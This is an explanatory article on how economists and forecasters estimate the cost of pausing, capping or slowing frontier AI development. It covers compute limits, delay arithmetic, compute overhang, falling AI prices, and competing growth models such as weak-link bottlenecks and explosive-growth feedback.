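# Estimates of the economic cost of pausing or capping frontier AI development

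## What a pause, a cap or a slowdown restricts, and how its cost is counted

The cost of pausing or capping frontier AI is what people would give up if governments or companies held back the most capable AI systems. Published estimates range from a few percent of the value of AI services to several times a year's gross domestic product (GDP, the market value of everything a country produces in a year). Some of that spread reflects disagreement about what AI will do for the economy, but much of it arises because authors estimate the cost of different rules and count different losses.

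Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date and the work of building their successors. Developers build and run these models with compute, meaning specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that powers them. Training uses compute to build or improve a model. Inference uses it to run a finished model for users, who pay for answers, code and other work, and it can continue under a ban on training new models. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) splits a developer's compute between serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. All three draw on the same chips, so a rule that takes chips from one use either frees them for another or leaves them idle.

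### Forms of restraint

A pause is a halt to frontier development for a stated time or until some condition is met, and a moratorium is a pause imposed by law or treaty. The best-known request for a pause is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published that March with more than 31,000 signatures. Its signatories called on all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not act quickly, but said they were not asking for a pause on AI development in general. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) uses the same GPT-4 threshold, but its proposed pause would last until developers know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control.

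A cap is a lasting limit on training compute, total compute or capability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps a run takes) and leave existing applications in use. Other proposals limit capability. A 2025 statement published by the Future of Life Institute calls for a prohibition on superintelligence, AI that outdoes humans at all cognitive tasks, until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for building it. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

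A slowdown lets frontier development continue at less than full speed. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to "pace" automated AI research, and the word has since covered most proposals of this type. That autumn Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing does not mean halting model training. He hoped it might give an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he was proposing legal speed limits on AI systems that improve AI systems, while calling an outright stop or pause infeasible and undesirable. His earlier proposal, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would restrict release instead, by giving the government power to block models that fail safety tests. A company could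 still train any model under that rule, so the cost would be that of a finished model it cannot sell.

*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives the most detailed list of options for slowing a single company. The group would introduce the four options roughly in order of difficulty.

- A temporary pause. Companies must spend all their compute on serving outside customers, so they keep earning but cannot train. Engineers could still find ways to run existing models more cheaply.
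- Minimum compute shares, for example 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research whose code and results the company publishes. That leaves 5 percent for making models more capable.
- A lag on research models. Companies may use AI in their own AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months or so earlier. The group recommends choosing either this lag or the minimum shares.
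- A risk ceiling. Outside assessors with employee-level access estimate the chance that a company's work causes an existential catastrophe, and the government requires the company to keep it below, for example, 1 percent a month.

### Five choices behind a cost figure

The cost of a "pause" cannot be meaningfully estimated without specifying what the rule restricts, whom it binds, how long it lasts, what happens afterwards, and what would have happened without it.

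Whether customers gain or lose compute at first depends on what a policy restricts. Gan supposes that an unrestricted company gives 45 percent of its compute to customers, 50 percent to capability research and 5 percent to safety. A rule that reserves 70 percent for customers would give them more compute at first, but they would lose out later because better models would arrive late. Gan also studies a safety-first policy, under which the company puts all its compute into safety research for a year, then repeats its original development path with part of its compute and uses the rest for safety research. Customers get nothing for 30 months. In Gan's scenario, this policy and a version of the minimum-share rule both delay AI that beats top human experts at nearly all cognitive work from month 18 to month 30, so an estimate of the cost of "a twelve-month delay" would not distinguish between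 them.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, says "pacing" is a vague term that could cover many measures. It favours moving chips and staff from the riskiest research to inference, new applications and safety work, and argues that this kind of slowdown need not slow innovation overall. How far that is true depends on how much more value people can get from existing models.

A rule that binds only American companies works for only a short time. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead over China at four to eight months of raw capability. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted, since Chinese developers learn much from American models and algorithms. Scher and colleagues put the time gained by a lone US pause at around six months. After that, if Chinese developers carry on, the rule no longer keeps better models from the world. It only moves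 their supply, and the profit, to another country. The loss to the United States can then exceed the loss to the world as a whole. An international agreement could hold for years or decades, which makes it more useful for safety and potentially far more expensive.

Duration is the easiest of the five to state, and proposals range from six months to the several decades that Scher and colleagues contemplate. What happens after the rule ends is harder to state. Chip factories keep producing during a pause, which may create a compute overhang, a stock of chips that allows faster progress once the pause ends. The AI Futures Project regards idle compute under an international agreement as "dry tinder" for a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapses. Faster progress after a pause is a safety hazard, but it also reduces the estimated loss of output, because a quick recovery shortens the period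 of loss.

One of Gan's results depends heavily on such a recovery. The safety-first policy forgoes all the value that customers would have had from AI services over two years, but only 13 percent of the value over five. Because compute grows and models improve, the five-year total is 13.65 times the two-year total, so losing the first two years removes only about 7 percent of it. The other 6 points or so are lost in the next six months. From month 30 customers receive the same value as they would have without the policy, because Gan holds capability constant once it reaches the top of the scale and lets compute grow at the same rate under every rule. The loss would continue after month 30 if capability would have kept rising past that level, or if companies built fewer data centres because they could not train on them.

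The last choice is the counterfactual, the path the economy would have taken without the restriction. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, put current growth in advanced economies at about 2 percent a year and consider 4 to 5 percent a reasonable baseline with AI over the next 10 to 15 years. They also quote predictions of 10 to 15 percent from Amodei and 30 percent or more from the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner. The cost of the same pause varies greatly depending on which of these paths it is measured against. Unrestricted development is also not always the right comparison. IFP warns that if the risks of automated research begin to materialise and no careful policy is ready, public alarm could lead to cruder measures, such as a ban on AI data centres. A well-aimed slowdown might save money compared with such a ban.

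### Output, revenue, share value and welfare

People often quote four different losses as the cost of restraint, as though one could stand in for another.

Lost output is the fall in GDP, while lost revenue is the fall in AI companies' sales, and the two can change quite independently. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, found that companies producing AI models had grown extremely fast and accounted for a noticeable part of the software industry's gross output, while effects on the whole economy's productivity still appeared small. A company's revenue also includes money it passes on to chipmakers and power suppliers, and a customer who cannot buy a new model may spend the money on something else. Gan's 13 percent is a share of the value of AI services to their users, so it measures neither lost output nor lost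 revenue, and it is a very different sum from 13 percent of GDP.

AFP's *Slow the AI race?* (September 2026) discussed lost share value and described optimism about AI as the main driver of the past year's stock market gains. A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn over many years. A fall in prices therefore reflects years of lost expected profits at once, and adding it to those profits counts the same loss twice. Share prices also leave out what customers gain beyond the price they pay, and they can fall when profit merely passes from one company to a rival.

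Welfare covers everything that makes people better or worse off, and Moll and Imas note that GDP may not fully capture AI's contribution to it. For example, if a cure arrives two years late, the patients who die in the meantime lose far more than the national accounts record. Slowing AI could also improve welfare, above all by lowering the chance of catastrophe, a benefit that GDP forecasts normally ignore. Gan treats this benefit separately and reports lost services without weighting them by the chance that people survive to use them.

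### A two-year pause, worked through

If output grows 4 percent a year with unrestricted AI and 2 percent with restrictions, then after two years of restrictions it is (1.02/1.04)² of the unrestricted level, or 3.8 percent below it. Almost all of the total cost depends on what happens to output after those two years.

If growth returns to 4 percent after the pause, the gap stays at 3.8 percent permanently. Economists call this a level loss, because output is lower by a fixed share but growth is back to normal. If the idle chips and postponed ideas allow growth of 5 percent for a while, the gap closes about four years after the pause ends. If the pause turns into a permanent cap and growth stays at 2 percent, the result is a growth loss, in which the gap widens every year and reaches 32 percent after 20 years.

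To compare these options in a single figure, an author converts each year's loss to its present value by dividing the loss in year *t* by (1 + *r*) to the power *t*, where *r* is the discount rate. Later losses therefore count for less. The table uses the 3 percent a year that Gan applies to AI services.

| After the first two years | Gap after 2 years | Gap after 20 years | Present value of 20 years' losses |
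|---|---|---|---|
| Growth returns to 4 percent | 3.8 percent | 3.8 percent | 0.83 of a year's current output |
| Growth of 5 percent until the gap closes | 3.8 percent | none | 0.12 of a year's current output |
| Growth stays at 2 percent | 3.8 percent | 32 percent | 4.1 years' current output |

All three totals start from the same two years, and the largest is more than thirty times the smallest. Extending the count from 20 years to 40 also raises the cost of the plain level loss from 0.83 to 1.85 years of current output. With output growing at 4 percent and a discount rate of 3 percent, each later year adds slightly more than the one before, so the sum has no upper bound over an unlimited future. A headline such as "the pause costs two years of GDP" may depend as much on the discount rate and the cut-off date as on the pause.

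### The delay rule

A level loss is quicker to estimate when a restriction only makes everything happen later. If output grows at an annual rate *g* and the whole path is delayed by one year, output in any later year equals what it would otherwise have been the year before, which is 1/(1 + *g*) of the unrestricted level. The delay therefore lowers every later year's output by *g*/(1 + *g*), or about 2 percent at 2 percent growth and 23 percent at 30 percent growth.

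The loss from a delay of *n* years is 1 − 1/(1 + *g*)ⁿ, where *g* is the annual growth rate. If the six-month pause requested in 2023 had set the whole economy back by six months, output would have stayed about 1 percent lower on a 2 percent growth path and 12 percent lower on a 30 percent path. The two-year pause worked through above is equivalent to a one-year delay, because the economy grows almost exactly as much in two years at 2 percent as in one year at 4 percent, so the loss is *g*/(1 + *g*) at 4 percent growth, or 3.8 percent.

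The simple rule treats a pause as moving the entire economy back, including farms and hospitals, but a pause on frontier AI delays only the growth that new AI would have brought. If everything else keeps growing at 2 percent during a one-year pause, the loss is zero on a 2 percent growth path, 1.9 percent on a 4 percent path and about 22 percent on a 30 percent path. The rule therefore overstates the cost by the largest proportion when AI would have added the least growth.

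Growth may also speed up over time, which would make the same delay more costly. Losing a year costs 2 percent of output if the economy would have grown by 2 percent that year, and 23 percent if it would have grown by 30 percent. The delay itself has to be estimated, because it can differ from the length of the pause. In Gan's model, where compute keeps growing during a pause, a company that stops for twelve months resumes with more chips than it had, progresses faster from then on, and finishes less than twelve months late.

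## How limits on training and compute delay capability

To use the delay rule, an author has to know how far a restriction sets capability back. Developers make AI systems more capable by spending more compute on training and by finding better algorithms, which get more capability out of the same compute. They find those algorithms through experiments, which also use compute. A limit on chips therefore slows progress by both shrinking training runs and reducing research.

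### A forecast based on compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay AI capability. They measured capability by time horizon, a metric from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long people take to do it, that the model completes successfully half the time. Between 2019 and 2025, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months, and compute also grew exponentially.

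The model has two equations. In the first, *Y* = *F*(*AC*), the time horizon *Y* depends on training compute *C* multiplied by *A*, the quality of algorithms. If *A* doubles, a given number of chips does the work of twice as many. In the second, the yearly improvement in *A* is proportional to *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ, where *E* is the compute that developers spend on experiments. The exponent λ sets how much increasing *E* helps, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If *E* grows at a steady rate, *A* eventually grows at λ/β times that rate.

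Because horizon and compute both grew at steady rates, Whitfill and colleagues conclude that horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve that of the horizon. They estimate that ten times as much training compute, with the same algorithms, makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

They tested part of this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two families whose members share algorithms but differ in training compute. A single slope fitted both families well over about four orders of magnitude of compute, though the gains levelled off somewhat at the top of that range. They do not consider two families decisive evidence. They also estimate from their data that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 2-fold to 37-fold.

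One estimate of the effect of a slowdown uses OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and then more slowly. Under those projections, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. AI that completes week-long tasks half the time is delayed by only about two years, because most of the progress toward that milestone happens before the slowdown starts.

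In one variant, extra compute brings diminishing returns, as the levelling-off suggests, and the delay for week-long tasks rises from two years to seven. In the other, human researchers also contribute to algorithms and their numbers keep growing, and halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50.

The equations behind OpenAI's projection, which involves no policy, can also give a rough estimate of a cap's effect. This estimate assumes that research compute was growing fourfold a year before the cap, β is 1 and λ is 0.95 (values that reproduce the seven-month doubling). The cap then holds training and experimental compute flat while research continues, so algorithms keep improving, but more and more slowly. After two years, the horizon is 1.8 times its starting length, compared with almost 12 times without the cap, which puts capability about a year and a half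 behind. After five years, capability is more than four years behind.

### How the forecast looks after 2026

Progress has sped up since the forecast, and compute growth does not explain it. With a revised set of tasks, METR (2026) put the horizon's doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, about 2.4 times as fast as the seven-month trend. If horizon growth were strictly proportional to compute growth, compute growth would have had to rise from about fourfold a year to nearly thirtyfold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, put the growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI in its *Publications* for November 2026.

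A likely reason is that AI now does much of the research. Whitfill and colleagues treat experimental compute as the only bottleneck, which they say rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves AI ever faster on a fixed stock of chips. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put Anthropic's progress at about twice its historical rate, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate from METR's figures that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. The evidence is hard for outsiders to check, since Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

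In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that a twofold speed-up from extra research labour rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks. He still thinks compute could become a bottleneck later.

This has opposite effects on two kinds of limit. A limit on chips alone delays capability less if AI labour can partly replace experiments. In the variant with researchers, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by only about a third if effective research labour was growing as fast as compute and the limit does not slow it. The true effect is probably larger, since AI researchers run on chips too. A halt to frontier research, however, now prevents more capability gains per month than it would have in 2025, because developers would otherwise be moving faster.

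The forecast's timeline is also outdated. The more progress developers make before 2028, the fewer milestones a later slowdown can delay. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be able to replace the best human researchers in 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins.

METR's time horizon may also be a flawed measure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses the trend to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Estimates of delay depend mostly on the growth rate, so such an error should affect them little. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, raises a more serious problem. At 80 percent success, he finds that horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long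 as those OpenAI reports for its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. If he is right, a year's delay on METR's scale means losing less useful work than the scale suggests.

### Caps on training runs and caps on chips

A cap on the size of a training run leaves developers free to experiment below it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued past innovations and counted how many a developer could have made under various compute limits. It concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The caps that might slow it were one-tenth to one-hundredth of the compute developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

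If algorithms keep improving, a fixed cap on training compute allows more capable models every year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an estimate of threefold improvement a year, so a model that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would need about 1,000 in 2024. At that rate, a model trained at the limit of 10^24 operations in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would be as capable as one that took nine times as many operations two years earlier. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit to stop capability from rising.

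However, algorithms may improve much more slowly under a cap than they have in the past. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of the efficiency gains it estimates between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more at larger scale. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and training data. Developers who cannot train larger models would miss much of the benefit of such changes. The 88 percent figure is extrapolated from smaller experiments, but if it is roughly right, the threefold rate is probably too high for a strict cap.

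Neither type of cap stops improvement after initial training. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find in the *International AI Safety Report* that gains increasingly come from refining models for particular tasks and letting them use more compute on each answer. Customers could keep getting better answers from a model whose training had ended by paying for more compute per answer.

### What people can still gain from existing models

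Charlie_Guthmann (1 September 2026) asked in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?* how much GDP growth and capability growth the world would lose over one, five or more years if frontier training stopped and everything else continued. In the scenario, anyone can download models as good as the best of 2026. A team may fine-tune a model each year with perhaps a hundredth of the compute used to train it. Engineers keep improving harnesses, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks, and keep finding cheaper ways to run the models. Companies can reorganise their work around the models.

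The loss in output depends on how much of AI's future contribution existing models could still supply. Suppose again that output would grow 4 percent a year with unrestricted AI and 2 percent without any further gains from AI. The table shows how far output falls below the unrestricted path.

| Share of AI's extra growth that existing models supply | Loss after 1 year | Loss after 5 years | Loss after 20 years |
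|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 percent | 9.3 percent | 32 percent |
| Half | 1.0 percent | 4.7 percent | 18 percent |
| Three quarters | 0.5 percent | 2.4 percent | 9 percent |

The share would probably be high at first and fall as firms use up the best applications of models that no longer improve. If so, a short halt would cost little, and each extra year would cost more than the last.

The evidence on the size of the share is thin. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project argues, in a podcast interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), that AI frozen at its present level would still transform the world on the scale of the internet over 20 years. This is an informed judgement, but he gives no GDP figure. The small productivity effects that Carollo and colleagues found could mean either that most of the gains from current models are still to come or that those gains are modest.

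Existing AI still has a lot of room to spread. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems early in 2026. More than half the population used AI in some countries, but probably fewer than 10 percent did across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. By October, Stewart (2026) had reported in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily use had more than doubled. User numbers do not measure how much more people produce.

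Falling prices would help AI spread further. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

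Much of that fall would stop if developers could not release new models, and GPT-5.6 Luna is a new model. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) tracked list prices from January 2025 to July 2026 and found that existing models became only about 7 percent cheaper a year. Quality-adjusted prices per token (the unit of text by which companies charge) fell about 40 percent a year, entirely because more capable models entered the market at similar prices. Half of the total fall came in two months, when models such as DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and GPT-5 mini appeared.

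A halt that covered only the frontier would preserve more of the decline in the price of a given level of capability than a broader halt would, because developers could still release small models that match older large ones. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that prices fall five- to tenfold a year, with better algorithms contributing about threefold and cheaper hardware and stronger competition contributing the rest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts the contribution of hardware at about 1.3-fold a year and that of algorithms at between 1.5-fold and almost 7-fold. Multiplying the central figures for algorithms and hardware gives a fall of about fourfold a year.

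Roodman and Bye's data point to a similar rate. They find that the cost of a new performance level falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the frontier stood still, nobody would reach new levels, so every price would move to this slower rate of decline. A decline of four- or fivefold a year is therefore a more sensible assumption for a frontier pause than 13-fold.

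The price of finished work may not fall as much as the price of answers. Zhu could not establish that the quality-adjusted price of a completed task had fallen, although the data on this were poor. A firm also pays for failed attempts and for people to check the result, and those costs do not fall with the price of a token.

### Compute overhang and recovery after a pause

How much of the delay lasts after a pause depends mainly on what happens to chips during it. The equations of Whitfill and colleagues can be used to compare cases. Suppose all frontier training and research stops for two years, with the same values as in the cap example, and the chip stock then grows fourfold a year again.

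| Chip stock during the two-year halt | Stock at restart, compared with the start | Delay at restart | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing fourfold a year | 16 times | 1 year | none |
| Doubles each year | 4 times | 1.5 years | 1 year |
| Stays flat | the same | 2 years | 2 years |
| Shrinks by half in total | half | 2.25 years | 2.5 years |

The top row shows a full compute overhang. Developers restart with 16 times as many chips, so training compute is immediately back where it would have been. The remaining year of delay comes from algorithms, which are still behind. The extra chips then allow much larger experiments, and a year after the restart, capability is only about six weeks behind, so most of the two years' lost progress has been recovered.

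Actual recovery would be slower than this because the equations treat training as instantaneous and compute as the only input to research. Laboratories also need time to run experiments one after another and people to interpret them. Gan points out that even if developers catch up quickly after a pause, the first capability level above the frozen one arrives late by the pause's full length. Output would lag further, since firms need time to adopt new models.

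The full overhang also requires investors to keep paying for chips that nobody may use for frontier training. Demand from customers would support some of that spending, especially if falling prices bring in many new users. But companies build data centres partly because they expect to run better models in them, and a long or open-ended pause would weaken that expectation. The bottom rows of the table show the effect of weaker investment. If the stock of chips stays flat, the whole two years are lost for good. If chips wear out faster than companies replace them, progress resumes from a lower base and the lasting delay is longer than the pause. After the restart, growth might also stay below fourfold a year because investors fear another pause or chipmakers have closed production lines. The delay would then keep growing, as it does in the forecast based on OpenAI's spending.

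Governments might also deliberately prevent the overhang. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that if a US–Chinese agreement broke down, developers could resume with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as they had when the agreement began. If compute grew fourfold a year, it would reach those levels after about 20 and 40 months. If the deal collapses, he would like the parties to destroy the data centres built since it began, so that everyone returns to roughly where they started. Destroying them would rule out a quick recovery and end the services they were providing to customers.

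## Why forecasts of growth without a pause differ so much

A year's delay in AI capability costs the economy whatever it would have gained from that year of progress, and economists disagree about how large that gain would be. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares forecasts in which AI adds from 0.1 to 30 percentage points to annual growth over the next decade.

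Most forecasters start from the same theory of growth but disagree about how much human work AI can do, how soon firms will use it, and whether it can also do the research that leads to better technology.

### Output from labour, capital and ideas

A standard growth model has three ingredients, which one equation combines:

*Y* = *K*^0.4 × (*AL*)^0.6

Here *Y* is output, *K* is capital (machines, buildings and computers), *L* is the number of workers and *A* is the stock of ideas (everything people know about how to produce things). The exponents are the shares of US income that go to capital and labour, which Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) put at 40 and 60 percent in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*.

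Doubling both capital and workers doubles output, but doubling capital alone raises it by only 32 percent, because the same number of people have to use twice as many machines. A country whose workforce barely grows therefore needs new ideas as well as more investment to keep growing. In Korinek and colleagues' baseline economy without AI, ideas improve by 1.67 percent a year and the workforce grows by 0.33 percent, so output grows by 2 percent.

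Any number of people can use the same idea at once, unlike a machine. If a country doubled its capital, its workers and its stock of ideas, output would triple. But ideas come from research, and new ones get harder to find. On the figures Korinek and colleagues use, a lasting 10 percent increase in research raises the stock of ideas by only about 3.4 percent, and most of that increase takes decades to occur.

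For most of history, population growth supplied extra researchers. More ideas supported more people, who had more ideas. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) describes a second loop, in which more ideas lead to more AI systems, which produce more ideas. Tom Davidson studied this loop in a 2021 report. Economists who study this possibility often define "explosive growth" as growth of at least about 30 percent a year.

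### When machines can do the work

If AI and robots could do every job, firms could add workers by building them, and population would no longer limit output. Output would rise in proportion to capital. The yearly growth rate would equal the share of output invested times the yearly output per dollar of capital, minus the share of capital that wears out each year.

Using the capital figures of Korinek and colleagues, a dollar of capital produces about 29 cents of output a year, and 5 percent of capital wears out each year. An economy that invests a quarter of its output then grows about 2 percent a year. To grow 30 percent a year at the same rate of investment, it would need $1.40 of annual output from each dollar of capital, about five times as much. Full automation therefore leads to explosive growth only if the machines are also cheap relative to what they produce. An AI system that did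 $60,000 of work a year on $40,000 of hardware would exceed the $1.40 threshold, before counting electricity and upkeep.

Trammell and Korinek conclude in a review of growth models that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, because machines could make more machines. Automating research would speed up the increase but might not cause it alone. In a 2023 review of the arguments for explosive growth, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu also stressed how easily firms could multiply AI workers. They thought explosive growth was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but cautioned against high confidence.

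The GATE model, which Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI published in 2025, simulates this process with compute as the key form of capital. Investors buy compute. Developers use some of it to train AI that can do more kinds of tasks, and firms use the rest to run AI workers. The AI workers raise output, and investors spend part of the increase on more compute.

If AI also does research, the economy takes less and less time to double. New ideas raise the output of each dollar of capital, and higher output pays for more research.

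### How strong the feedback has to be

Full automation is an extreme assumption, and growth might speed up without it. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, worked out when this happens in an economy with several research sectors. Progress in one sector can help researchers in another. For example, better chips help people who write software. Higher output also pays for more research in every sector. Growth becomes explosive if these effects outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

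In one simulation, complete automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors led within six years to a singularity, a date at which growth in the model becomes infinite. No real economy could reach that point, so some assumption in the model would have to fail first, but growth could become very fast before it did.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives separate odds for three kinds of feedback. It puts the chance that better AI software could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50 percent, compared with 65 percent for better chip technology and 80 percent for producing more chips. Its arguments for these odds are qualitative.

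Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure the software feedback using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one score. They estimate that tripling the efficiency of algorithms raises a model's score by about 7 points. If each point made AI research 15 percent more productive, a 7-point gain would make it nearly three times as productive, roughly enough to triple efficiency again. Progress would then keep accelerating on its own, even without adding human researchers or training compute.

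Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each point on the index actually raises research productivity by 9 percent. They base this on reports from engineers at Anthropic that AI made them four times as productive, after the index had risen about 16 points. At 9 percent a point, a 7-point rise makes research only about 1.8 times as productive, so each round of improvement is weaker than the last. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would put the feedback further below the threshold, but they also think the effect of each point has been growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had risen 100-fold in six months.

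With the 9 percent figure, feedback stays below the threshold, but the equations still imply that algorithms eventually improve a little over twice as fast as they would without it. METR's later estimate that Anthropic was progressing at twice its historical rate therefore does not show that the process has become self-sustaining.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration in AI research might add little to GDP for a while. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. AI might advance very fast in mathematics and software, where answers are easy to check, and much more slowly in messier work. They consider this more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration. They also cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment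 over three years. A pause during a narrow acceleration would hold back a lot of capability but much less output.

### Tasks that AI cannot do

The main argument against explosive growth is that production depends on many tasks, and the ones that are hardest to improve limit the gains from improving the rest. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones developed this argument in a 2017 paper. For example, a law firm that could review documents instantly and for free would still have to wait for a judge to rule.

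How much the weak links matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5, which means that tasks are poor substitutes for one another. At that value, if AI could do certain tasks in unlimited quantities at no cost, total output would be the following multiple of its present level:

| Share of spending on the tasks AI does for free | If freed workers and machines stand idle | If they move to the remaining tasks |
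|---|---|---|
| 2 percent, roughly software's share of US GDP | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| 30 percent | 1.4 | 2 |
| 50 percent | 2 | 4 |
| 90 percent | 10 | 100 |

Perfect AI for half the economy would produce a one-time increase in output, fourfold at most. The possible increase grows without limit only as AI comes close to doing everything. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) concludes that the vast majority of weak links, the tasks that hold back total output, have to disappear before growth accelerates. He points out that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

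In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) fitted a model of this kind to the history of major US sectors. They found that machines had improved at individual tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers had. The gains from automation therefore come mainly from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which keep improving. Automation accounts for about half of past growth, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists.

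The paper's projections cover a wide range. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes results in which output is 4 percent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In the paper's fastest scenario, which extends the rapid progress of computer chips to everything, growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). So growth can become very fast even in a model with weak links, if automation is fast enough.

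### Tasks worth automating within a decade

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses a simpler method and reaches one of the lowest estimates. He multiplies the share of the economy in which firms could profitably use AI within ten years by the savings they would make there. AI Frontiers reports his estimates as 5 percent of output for that share and 0.71 percent for the resulting productivity gain over the decade, which implies average savings of about 14 percent.

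Acemoglu's estimate of the share is small because he expects AI to do well mainly at tasks with a clear measure of success and a simple link between action and result, such as working out a tax return. Success in diagnosing a cough or teaching teenagers depends on context and may be hard to judge even afterwards. He expects AI to learn such work by imitating people, and so to do it no better than the average person.

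AI Frontiers compares Daron Acemoglu's estimate of 0.71 percent with growth of 18 percent a year in one of Anton Korinek's earlier scenarios and calls the difference 25-fold. But 0.71 percent is a ten-year total, or about 0.07 percent a year, so the annual rates differ more than 200-fold.

Other forecasters differ mainly over how fast firms will adopt AI. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, expects a gain of about half a percentage point a year, while the bank Goldman Sachs expects 1.5 points. The OECD's economists give more weight to regulation, licensing and legal liability, which are especially strict in health care. Goldman Sachs compares AI with electricity and expects the prospect of profit to drive investment despite such obstacles. Electrification took about 40 years and computerisation about 20. If AI adoption is that slow, a short pause would cost little, because firms would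 still be learning to use the models they already have.

### How each side answers the other

Economists who expect fast growth accept that bottlenecks exist but doubt that they will last. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, mainly because automation would come sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume. Korinek's earlier scenarios place tasks on a continuous scale of difficulty, with AI gradually able to do harder ones, whereas Acemoglu divides tasks into easy and hard.

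The elasticity of substitution is uncertain. The value of 0.5 comes from a study of three broad groups of occupations, and Korinek and colleagues note that other estimates range from below one to above one. If it were above one, an unlimited supply of a single task would make output unlimited, and the weak-link argument would fail. That seems very hard to believe for the economy as a whole, since no amount of software can replace food. Values slightly below one are easier to believe, and they would make bottlenecks much milder than in the table.

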